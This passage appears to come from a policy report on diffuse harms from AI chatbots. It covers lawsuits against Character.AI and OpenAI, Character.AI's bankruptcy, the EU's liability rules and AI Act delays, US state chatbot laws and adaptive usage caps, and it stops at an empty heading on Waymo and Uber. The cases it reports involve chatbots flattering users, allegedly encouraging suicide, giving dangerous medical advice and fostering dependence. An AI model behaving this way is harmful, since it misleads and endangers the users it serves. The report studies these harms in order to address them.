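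AI can also help reporters find patterns they could not find by hand. Spending two minutes on each of the audit's 151,872 answers would take one person about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. Dewey Digital wrote software for its study, and a newsroom could use a language model to sort complaints to a consumer agency, much as Rowe and colleagues sorted millions of Reddit posts. Reporters would still have to check the results by hand. Software is less useful for interviewing people who have something to lose by talking. To establish what OpenAI knew and when, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom feared for their jobs.

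## Liability and the courts

A court can order a company to pay for harm it caused. This duty to pay, called liability, compensates victims and gives companies a reason to spend money on preventing harm.

Suppose an assistant's flattery leads users into bad decisions that cost them $50 million a year in total, and the developer could prevent this for $10 million a year, mostly in lost subscriptions. If the developer had to compensate every victim, fixing the assistant would save it $40 million a year. No official would have to know anything about flattery or tell the company how to reduce it.

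### When liability fails

In practice, few victims may sue. Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with regulation included the chance that a company would escape suit. That chance is high when each loss is small, the harm appears years later, or nobody can tell who caused it, and diffuse harms usually have all of these features. If only one victim in 20 sued and won, the developer in the example would pay $2.5 million a year, much less than the cost of the fix. The developer would have a financial reason to make the fix only if more than one victim in five sued and won.

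Courts can make up for lawsuits that victims never bring by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Even if the developer paid ten times each successful plaintiff's loss, the fix would save it money only if more than one victim in 50 won.

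Liability also gives a company less reason to prevent harm when the damages would exceed what it can pay. Suppose a product has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A rich company faces an expected loss of $100 million and would spend $10 million to prevent it. A company with assets of $50 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $5 million and the same precaution isn't worth buying. Large AI developers could pay for most individual injuries, but perhaps not for a small loss to every user. A loss of $100 to each of 1.2 billion people would total $120 billion.

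Liability also works poorly when a regulator knows more about the risk than the company does. AI developers know their own models best, but users' conversations alone cannot show whether a product gradually raises the rate of depression or lowers exam results. A regulator that could collect usage data from every developer and link them to health or school records might know more than any one company. Regulators do not yet have this advantage, as the lack of surveillance data on chatbot delusions shows.

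Shavell concluded that liability works well for typical accidents, while serious hazards to health and the environment call for regulation. A chatbot that makes millions of people slightly worse at thinking for themselves is more like air pollution than a car crash. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who cannot tell which companies are riskiest has to set one standard for all of them, and liability gives the riskier ones a reason to exceed it.

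### Proving that a product caused an injury

A plaintiff in the United States usually has to show that a product more likely than not caused the injury. Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether the product can cause such an injury) from specific causation (whether it did so in this case).

If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by R, and does so only by adding new cases, the probability that it caused a particular user's illness is

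(R − 1)/R.

In the earlier example of a rare illness, there were 440 cases among 4.4 million people without the product and 528 with it. R is therefore 1.2, and the probability that the product caused a given patient's illness is one in six. If the court had no other evidence, all 528 patients would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 88 illnesses it caused. If R were 2.1, the probability would be 52 per cent and every patient could win, including the nearly half who would have fallen ill anyway.

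Plaintiffs therefore look for evidence about the individual. Chatbot users have an advantage over smokers here, because their saved conversations show what the product told them and when. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents people suing OpenAI, writes that 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT persuaded him over three months that death was freedom. It adds that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. These details help rule out other explanations, but they come from one side of a lawsuit.

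When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the company replied that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. A court would have to weigh that history against what the chatbot wrote. Someone whose judgement has slowly deteriorated would have much less evidence, perhaps thousands of ordinary messages, none of them decisive.

### Class actions

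A class action allows a few people to sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which makes small losses worth a lawyer's time. In the earlier example of a million people who each overpay by ten dollars, a lawyer who received a quarter of the compensation would earn $2.5 million.

US federal courts generally allow a class to seek damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those specific to each person. A claim that customers were all overcharged by the same amount easily meets this test. Claims of psychological injury seldom do, because each user had different conversations and a different medical history. On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Data collection suits a class action because a company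 may well collect data from millions of children in the same way.

Each class member must also have an actual injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages in federal court for the error, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to anyone. A similar rule would exclude AI users who face a higher risk of harm but have not yet been harmed.

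Companies can also block class actions by contract. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) began with a couple who paid $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that the company had advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a contract that made them pursue the claim alone, in private arbitration. Hardly anyone would do that for $30. An AI company can put a similar clause in its terms of use.

A court in San Francisco coordinates many of the California suits over injuries from ChatGPT, which saves repeated work on the same evidence. The suits are not a class action, and each plaintiff still has to prove an individual injury.

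### The Character.AI cases

The most important ruling so far concerns Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. She alleged that intimate conversations with the chatbots had led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to kill himself (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

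On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the claims. The companies had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's replies, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the replies were speech. The ruling also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed.

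A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. But the ruling supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existing law can apply to new technology, since Conway applied ordinary product law to a chatbot without a new statute.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia before a jury heard the case, and also with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to court filings from January 2026. The terms are undisclosed. Settlements spare families a trial, but they leave later plaintiffs without a finding on causation, and documents that a trial would have made public can stay private.

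Character Technologies had changed its product by then. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The ban reduced the danger to minors, the group behind the most prominent lawsuits, at least for those who gave their true age. Adults could still hold such conversations.

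### A company that cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that potential liabilities from lawsuits had contributed, but it would have been in financial trouble without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, citing the news site 404 Media, that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

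The company auctioned its assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the winning bids as more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and some other assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. In bankruptcy, secured lenders are normally paid before injured users, so little may remain for anyone who has not already received a settlement.

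Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites a complaint by Kentucky alleging that the platform had more than 21.6 million US accounts. Divided equally among them, $52 million would be only about $2.40 each.

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as bankruptcy law allows. If the court approves the sale after a hearing on 7 and 8 December, the new owner may be able to keep running the same chatbots after the company is gone, without taking on claims for their past harms.

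There was plenty of money in 2024, when, Dupré reports, Google put $2.7 billion into the deal in which the founders returned to it. Garcia's lawyers had also sued Google, and Conway let claims against it proceed, so the families who settled were not relying on Character Technologies alone. People whose injuries take longer to appear may find it harder to get compensation, because the company went bankrupt less than five years after its founding. If its chatbots harmed teenagers in ways that show only in their twenties, many of them will discover the harm after the money is gone.

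State governments had more influence on the sale than individual victims could expect. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia later opposed the sale of users' data. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

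### Suits against OpenAI

OpenAI had over 20 lawsuits pending against it in June 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

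Most states have a consumer protection statute that lets the attorney general sue companies for deceiving the public. The state has to show that a company's claims were misleading, but usually not that they injured a particular person. This avoids the need to prove specific causation, which is often the hardest problem for diffuse harms.

Nearly every attorney general had already asked 13 AI companies for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings in a joint letter, which the State of Connecticut published. Florida then sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

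On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Most of the examples involve suicide, violence, delusions or dangerous medical advice, but the complaints also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Few individuals could sue over either of those last two harms. The states also cite the flattery of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates users into depending on its models.

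Oregon followed with a lawsuit on 17 November. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), the state is claiming $2.035 billion, more than $450 per resident, and accuses OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about safety. Oregon also wants the company to adopt stronger safeguards, OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports.

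The demand for safeguards matters because a company can respond to a deception suit by making more modest claims without changing the product. A court can also order changes to the product, but it then has to decide which features cause the harm, and that raises the question of general causation again. Deception suits also do little about harms the company never promised to prevent.

### How long the courts have taken

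As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot developer liable for injuring a user. The litigation has consisted mainly of accusations, settlements and one preliminary ruling.

| Date | Event | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | Allegation |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | Preliminary ruling |
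| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Allegation |
| January 2026 | Filings disclose the Character.AI settlements | Agreement, no finding of fault |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Allegation |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Allegation |
| October 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy | Court supervises the sale |
| November 2026 | Oregon sues OpenAI | Allegation |

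In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about a false ChatGPT claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge noted OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The journalist who received the claim had not believed it, and Walters had suffered no financial loss. People who suffer mild harms from AI could face the same objections.

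Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and the first ruling in Garcia's case came 32 months later. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2026, so without the settlement, a verdict would have come at least 50 months after the launch, and an appeal would have taken longer. ChatGPT has been available for four years without a verdict over an injury to a user.

In the earlier exposure model, which caps users at 800 million, the product would harm about 770,000 people in 32 months and 1.9 million in 50 months.

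Companies often act before a court makes them. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025, and by 23 September the company had taken steps that "encouraged" California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The lawsuit was not the only pressure on OpenAI, which also faced press coverage and a Senate hearing in those weeks. Still, a correction within a month is far faster than any verdict, and the threat of liability probably affects the correction lag more than judgments do.

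### What severe cases do for mild harms

Almost all the private lawsuits concern deaths, psychosis or serious physical illness, and the plaintiffs know which product they blame. Millions of users with milder harms benefit only if the company's response reaches them too. If OpenAI makes its model less flattering for everyone to prevent suicides, it also helps a user whose assistant praises his bad business plan. Parental controls and better replies to people in crisis may not help him on their own.

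Companies have a reason to fix only the part of a fault that causes severe injuries. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 severe injuries that cost the victims $1 million each, and also costs 100 million people $20 each through slightly worse decisions. The total damage is $3 billion, but lawsuits will probably cover only the severe injuries. The company then has a strong incentive to prevent those injuries and almost none to prevent the other $2 billion in damage, especially if the fault, such as a tendency to flatter users, keeps customers subscribing.

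Claims for small losses can succeed in court when the loss is definite and someone has kept the evidence. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and knew the exact price difference. A student who learned a little less because of an AI tutor has no such record and no exact figure for the loss. The tribunal also held the airline responsible rather than the chatbot's developer, so even a hundred similar cases might put little pressure on developers.

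### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make causation easier to prove. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. The new text explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

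Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But someone with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once a claimant has shown a defect, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.

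A further rule helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case because it is technically or scientifically complex. They need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The new rules help most when the company holds the evidence a claimant needs. They may help less when good evidence exists but shows only a modest rise in risk. In the earlier example, where a product raised the risk of an illness by a fifth, a patient who proved a defect might benefit from the presumption of causation. The company could then reply that five in six patients would have fallen ill anyway. The directive does not settle whether such statistics are enough to rebut the presumption, so national courts will have to decide.

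The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so someone diagnosed with psychosis after months of chatbot use could claim compensation. It also covers death, physical injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so people steered by an assistant towards overpriced products would have to rely on other laws. Loneliness or weaker critical thinking would not qualify without a medical diagnosis.

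Under the directive, claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but people whose injuries were slow to appear can have up to 25 years. The longer limit helps them only if the company still exists and can pay.

The European Commission proposed the revision in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the revised rules will start to apply more than four years after they were proposed. A separate proposal from the same month, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, including some discrimination claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal.

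Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing app counts as a new product. The first judgments on chatbots under the revised directive are therefore probably years away. But the proposal already covered software in general, so legislators did not have to start again when chatbots became popular.

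## Regulation

Most lawsuits over chatbots began after a death or a breakdown. A regulator can act earlier, without having to show that a product injured any particular person. A rule that makes lenders test their credit-scoring models for bias, for example, helps applicants who would never find out why a lender refused them. But a regulator who acts early has to write the rules before anyone knows much about the harm.

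### The Collingridge and evidence dilemmas

In the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to change only while its effects are hard to foresee. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In 1910 a city could have restricted cars easily, but few people foresaw smog or congestion. A century later both problems are well known, but restrictions are harder because many people live in suburbs where they need a car to get to work.

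Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily reverse and monitoring closely for signs of error, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A developer can change an AI assistant overnight, which seems to suit this approach, but the arrangements that grow up around the assistant are harder to reverse, as in the earlier examples of the hospital that no longer has its record-keeping staff and the town that has lost its newspaper.

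The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people open to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming hard to change, and the report adds that ineffective rules can become hard to change too.

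The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake governments should prefer to risk. Its contributors disagree about how dangerous AI is. Kapoor and Kasirzadeh belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 one. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, including risks to jobs and human autonomy, and leaves out bias and privacy. A government seeking evidence about biased lending, which often involves older and simpler models, would have to look elsewhere.

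### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, with bans on a few uses, strict duties for "high-risk" ones and disclosure requirements for some others. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the Act would have had no such chapter. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

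| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | The delay becomes law |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply |
| December 2026 | Bans apply to AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
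| December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to uses such as hiring, lending and education |
| August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices |

The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it meets an official European standard. Where no standard exists, companies have to work out for themselves what the Act requires. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

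The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postpones the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late standards and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities.

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, or 12 months after for regulated products, and no later than the present dates (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The Council and Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies now know when they must comply, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

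The European Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, while the original Act took more than three years. EU legislators can therefore act quickly when a deadline is close. If the high-risk rules start on the new schedule, the first of them will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

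### Which diffuse harms the Act reaches

The high-risk rules are the part of the Act that best fits diffuse harms. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among high-risk uses. Companies that supply such systems will have to check their data for bias even if nobody has complained. In the EU, these rules would cover a lender whose model penalises the residents of certain postcodes.

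This is also the part that the EU delayed. Suppose European lenders use AI to judge 30 million loan applications a year, and biased models wrongly reject one in 1,000. A 16-month delay would then mean 40,000 more wrongful rejections, assuming the rules would have prevented them all. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, or €1,700 to €5,100 per wrongful rejection in this example. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a wrongful rejection harms the applicant, and on the harms from other high-risk uses. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical.

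The amended rules also exempt systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. A company that redesigns a biased hiring tool in 2028 could therefore face duties it would have avoided by leaving the tool alone. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old faults unfixed, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The amendment should also make bias easier to notice, because it lets more companies use data on people's ethnicity, under safeguards, to find and correct bias. European privacy law restricts the use of such data, but without the data companies cannot easily tell whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group.

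The bans cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. They apply only when the harm to a person or group is significant, so a flattering assistant that costs each user a few euros would probably not be banned. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL reminded its members. This does little to prevent flattery or dependence, because people who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI. The Act does not directly address the gradual loss of skills or the closure of newspapers.

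Critics disagree about whether the Act is too weak or too strict. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that under the Commission's proposals, someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model without knowing it. The legal scholar Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only provided more time. Both could be right, because a rule can be expensive to follow and still fail to protect people while it is on hold.

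### Faster rules in the United States

Some American states have moved much faster on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, about a year after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's death. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law mainly requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are talking to an AI.

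By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most of the 12 cover disclosure, protection of minors, crisis procedures and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed one. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills in September to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

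Some provisions reach milder harms too. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going (summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*). The state can object to these techniques even if no child has had a breakdown.

Oregon and Washington also let users sue for statutory damages, a sum that the law sets in advance. This makes small losses worth suing over. Suppose a chatbot costs each of a million users $5 and the law sets damages at $1,000. If one user in 100 sued and won, the company would pay $10 million, twice the total loss. Ordinary compensation for those 10,000 people would be $50,000.

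Besides spending on elections, companies try to influence these laws. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that they have tried to write the safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Because of how they define a companion chatbot, most of the 12 laws cover only chatbots with human-like traits, so a businesslike assistant that gives millions of people slightly bad advice may not be covered.

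School districts can act even faster than states because they need no legislation. In September 2026, the country's two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

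The bans came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, when research had established little about the lasting effects of AI in schools. They may also block useful tutoring at school without preventing the uses that help students least, such as having a chatbot do their homework at home.

### Attempts to override state laws

AI companies and some federal politicians want one national rule in place of many state ones. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a federal law overriding them, with an exception for child safety. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depends on judges and Congress.

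PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that Congress was still leaving a gap for the states to fill in June 2026. A federal override that exempts child safety would threaten companion chatbot laws less than most state AI laws, although it could still put their protections for adults at risk.

Courts can also block state laws for restricting speech. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that federal judges have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on election deepfakes because the laws might suppress parody and satire. A state that restricts what a chatbot can say may face a similar challenge, and Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's replies are speech.

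### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

A fixed rule forces legislators to guess how dangerous a technology is. They could instead limit how many people use it at first, and raise the limit as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this approach, an adaptive speed limit, gives the best protection against the worst case.

The company can choose any scale up to the cap but faces a prohibitive penalty above it, and it cannot shrink the technology later.

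A simplified example shows why this can be better than either a ban or no rule. Suppose a new AI product has a 60 per cent chance of being good, in which case it benefits each user by $10 a year. Otherwise it costs each user $20 a year. Up to 100 million people want it, and one year with 10 million users is enough to show which kind it is. With two years to consider, the public can expect the following results:

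| Policy | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −$200 million | −$200 million | −$400 million |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 10 million users, lifted if the product is good | −$20 million | $520 million | $500 million |

With the cap, the public loses $20 million on average in the first year, which is the cost of learning whether the product is harmful. In the second year, there is a 60 per cent chance that 100 million people use the product and the public gains $1 billion, and a 40 per cent chance that the public loses $200 million because the first 10 million users cannot give the product up.

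If the company bore only a quarter of any harm, it would not choose this cautious path by itself. It would expect $800 million over two years ($4 per user per year) from launching to everyone at once, compared with $620 million from starting small.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, assuming a finite number of possible scales. Other policies may look good in advance but give the regulator reason to change course once the company has expanded or new information has arrived. This advantage matters in practice, since the EU postponed its high-risk rules only days before they were due. But the proof assumes a regulator who keeps pursuing the public interest, and lobbying can still undo a good policy.

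Slowing down also gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by changing the law or improving the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time but is less likely to do so at a larger scale.

For diffuse harms, a cap has another benefit that their model does not include. It leaves some people without the product, and if a lottery decides who gets it first, those people form a proper control group. A cap of 10 million users and a waiting list of the same size would be enough to detect the rise in the rare illness described earlier.

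A cap is much less useful for an assistant that already has more than a billion users, although a regulator could still apply one to a new feature. Caps also work poorly when harms are slow to appear. If a product might cause an illness only after five years, the cap has to stay low for five years, and the public loses the benefits during that time if the product turns out to be safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot by building them. Their claim about harm is easier to defend for catastrophes than for the deaths and delusions that plaintiffs blame on chatbots.

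### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is trying out a rule that loosens with experience. In October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
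- A physician reviews the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription in 200, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients, and about a 92 per cent chance among the first 500. For a mistake that affects one patient in 10,000, the chance is only 5 per cent by the 500th patient. Drug trials have the same weakness, which is one reason regulators sometimes withdraw medicines years after approving them. This is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most bad reactions are mild and stop when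 the patient stops the treatment, but the same thresholds would be much too low for heart medication.

The stages also differ from a speed limit because they restrict how much the AI does without supervision, not how many patients it treats, though each stage ends after a set number of patients. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy, the regulator would review those patients' results, and a run of bad prescriptions among the first 100 would delay the second stage. If a pilot instead moves on automatically at the 101st patient, the regulator may not use the evidence from the first 100.

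### Whether early rules do more harm than good

People who distrust early regulation mainly complain that rules written in ignorance may put mistakes into law, and that they restrict people who may be doing no harm. Curl and Rozenshtein give several reasons to take the first complaint seriously. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and many are mutually exclusive, so a law that required one could make a system less fair by another. Restricting automated decisions can also send people back to human officials who have biases of their own. A chatbot whose developer fears penalties may refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

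Colorado had a milder version of the problem. In May 2024 it passed a pioneering law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, then postponed it until at least June 2026. The state avoided locking in its mistake, but the law protected nobody for two years.

The second complaint applies more to the school bans than to the companion chatbot laws. States passed most of the chatbot laws after families blamed chatbots for specific deaths, and requiring a chatbot to remind users that it is an AI restricts them very little. A district-wide ban covers students whom AI would have helped, as it did on average in the Sierra Leone trial, as well as students it would have harmed.

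Uncertain evidence can still justify a restriction. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI feature costs its users $300 million a year, and that otherwise it is worth $50 million a year to them. Allowing it risks an average loss of $60 million a year, while banning it forgoes an average benefit of $40 million, so a temporary ban is reasonable. The ban is no longer worthwhile if the chance of harm falls below about 14 per cent. Officials therefore need a way to find out whether it has, which is harder when the ban covers everyone because nobody is using the feature.

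A school district could solve this by banning AI in some randomly chosen schools and allowing it in others. Detecting a small effect this way would take tens of thousands of students in each group. Few districts are that large, but New York City and Los Angeles are.

Waiting to regulate also has drawbacks, because existing rules can then set priorities that nobody chose. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, cite a 2024 study of deepfakes on American social media. Platforms removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws existed only against copyright infringement.

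Legislators can revise a rule that turns out badly, but they hear more about some mistakes than others. When the European Commission consulted on changing the AI Act, several business representatives asked for a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and members of the public opposed one. Businesses know what compliance costs them, and the Commission could estimate the savings from the changes. People seldom know when a biased model has turned them down, so a rule that is too strict will probably attract complaints sooner than one that is too weak. A regulator that made companies collect and publish evidence of harm as a condition of expanding would hear about both kinds of mistake.

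## Markets, insurance and corrections by the companies themselves

Companies sometimes fix a harmful product without waiting for a court or a regulator, because they expect to lose customers if they don't. Competition can correct a harm this way when buyers notice it, blame the right seller, dislike it enough to leave, and can switch to a seller that does better.

### When customers force a correction

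In the simplest economic models of product safety, buyers know the risks and pay less for a dangerous product, so neglecting safety costs a company money even if nobody sues. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews later models with more realistic assumptions. The less buyers know about a product's safety, the further companies' precautions tend to fall short. A good reputation can partly substitute for that information, though less well when many companies sell similar products.

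Diffuse harms from AI often don't meet these conditions. When an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, the error is hard for the user to notice because they already believe the opinion. When people use several products, it is hard to tell which one caused the harm. For example, a student whose writing has got worse over two years may have used three assistants and a grammar checker throughout. People may also like products that harm them, as many smokers do.

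Users can easily switch between AI assistants because the main ones have free versions, but switching helps only if the alternatives are better. Some people harmed by AI were never customers. If a biased screening tool rejects a job applicant, she cannot switch to a different one, because the employer bought the tool.

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and its flattery leads a million of them into a bad decision each year. Of these, 100,000 realise the advice was bad, 50,000 blame the assistant, 40,000 want to leave and 20,000 leave for something better. If the flattery also keeps one in 1,000 of the other 99 million users from leaving, the company retains 99,000 users it would have lost. The flattery then produces a net gain of 79,000 users, and a competitor that removed it would do worse.

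### Waymo, Cruise and Uber

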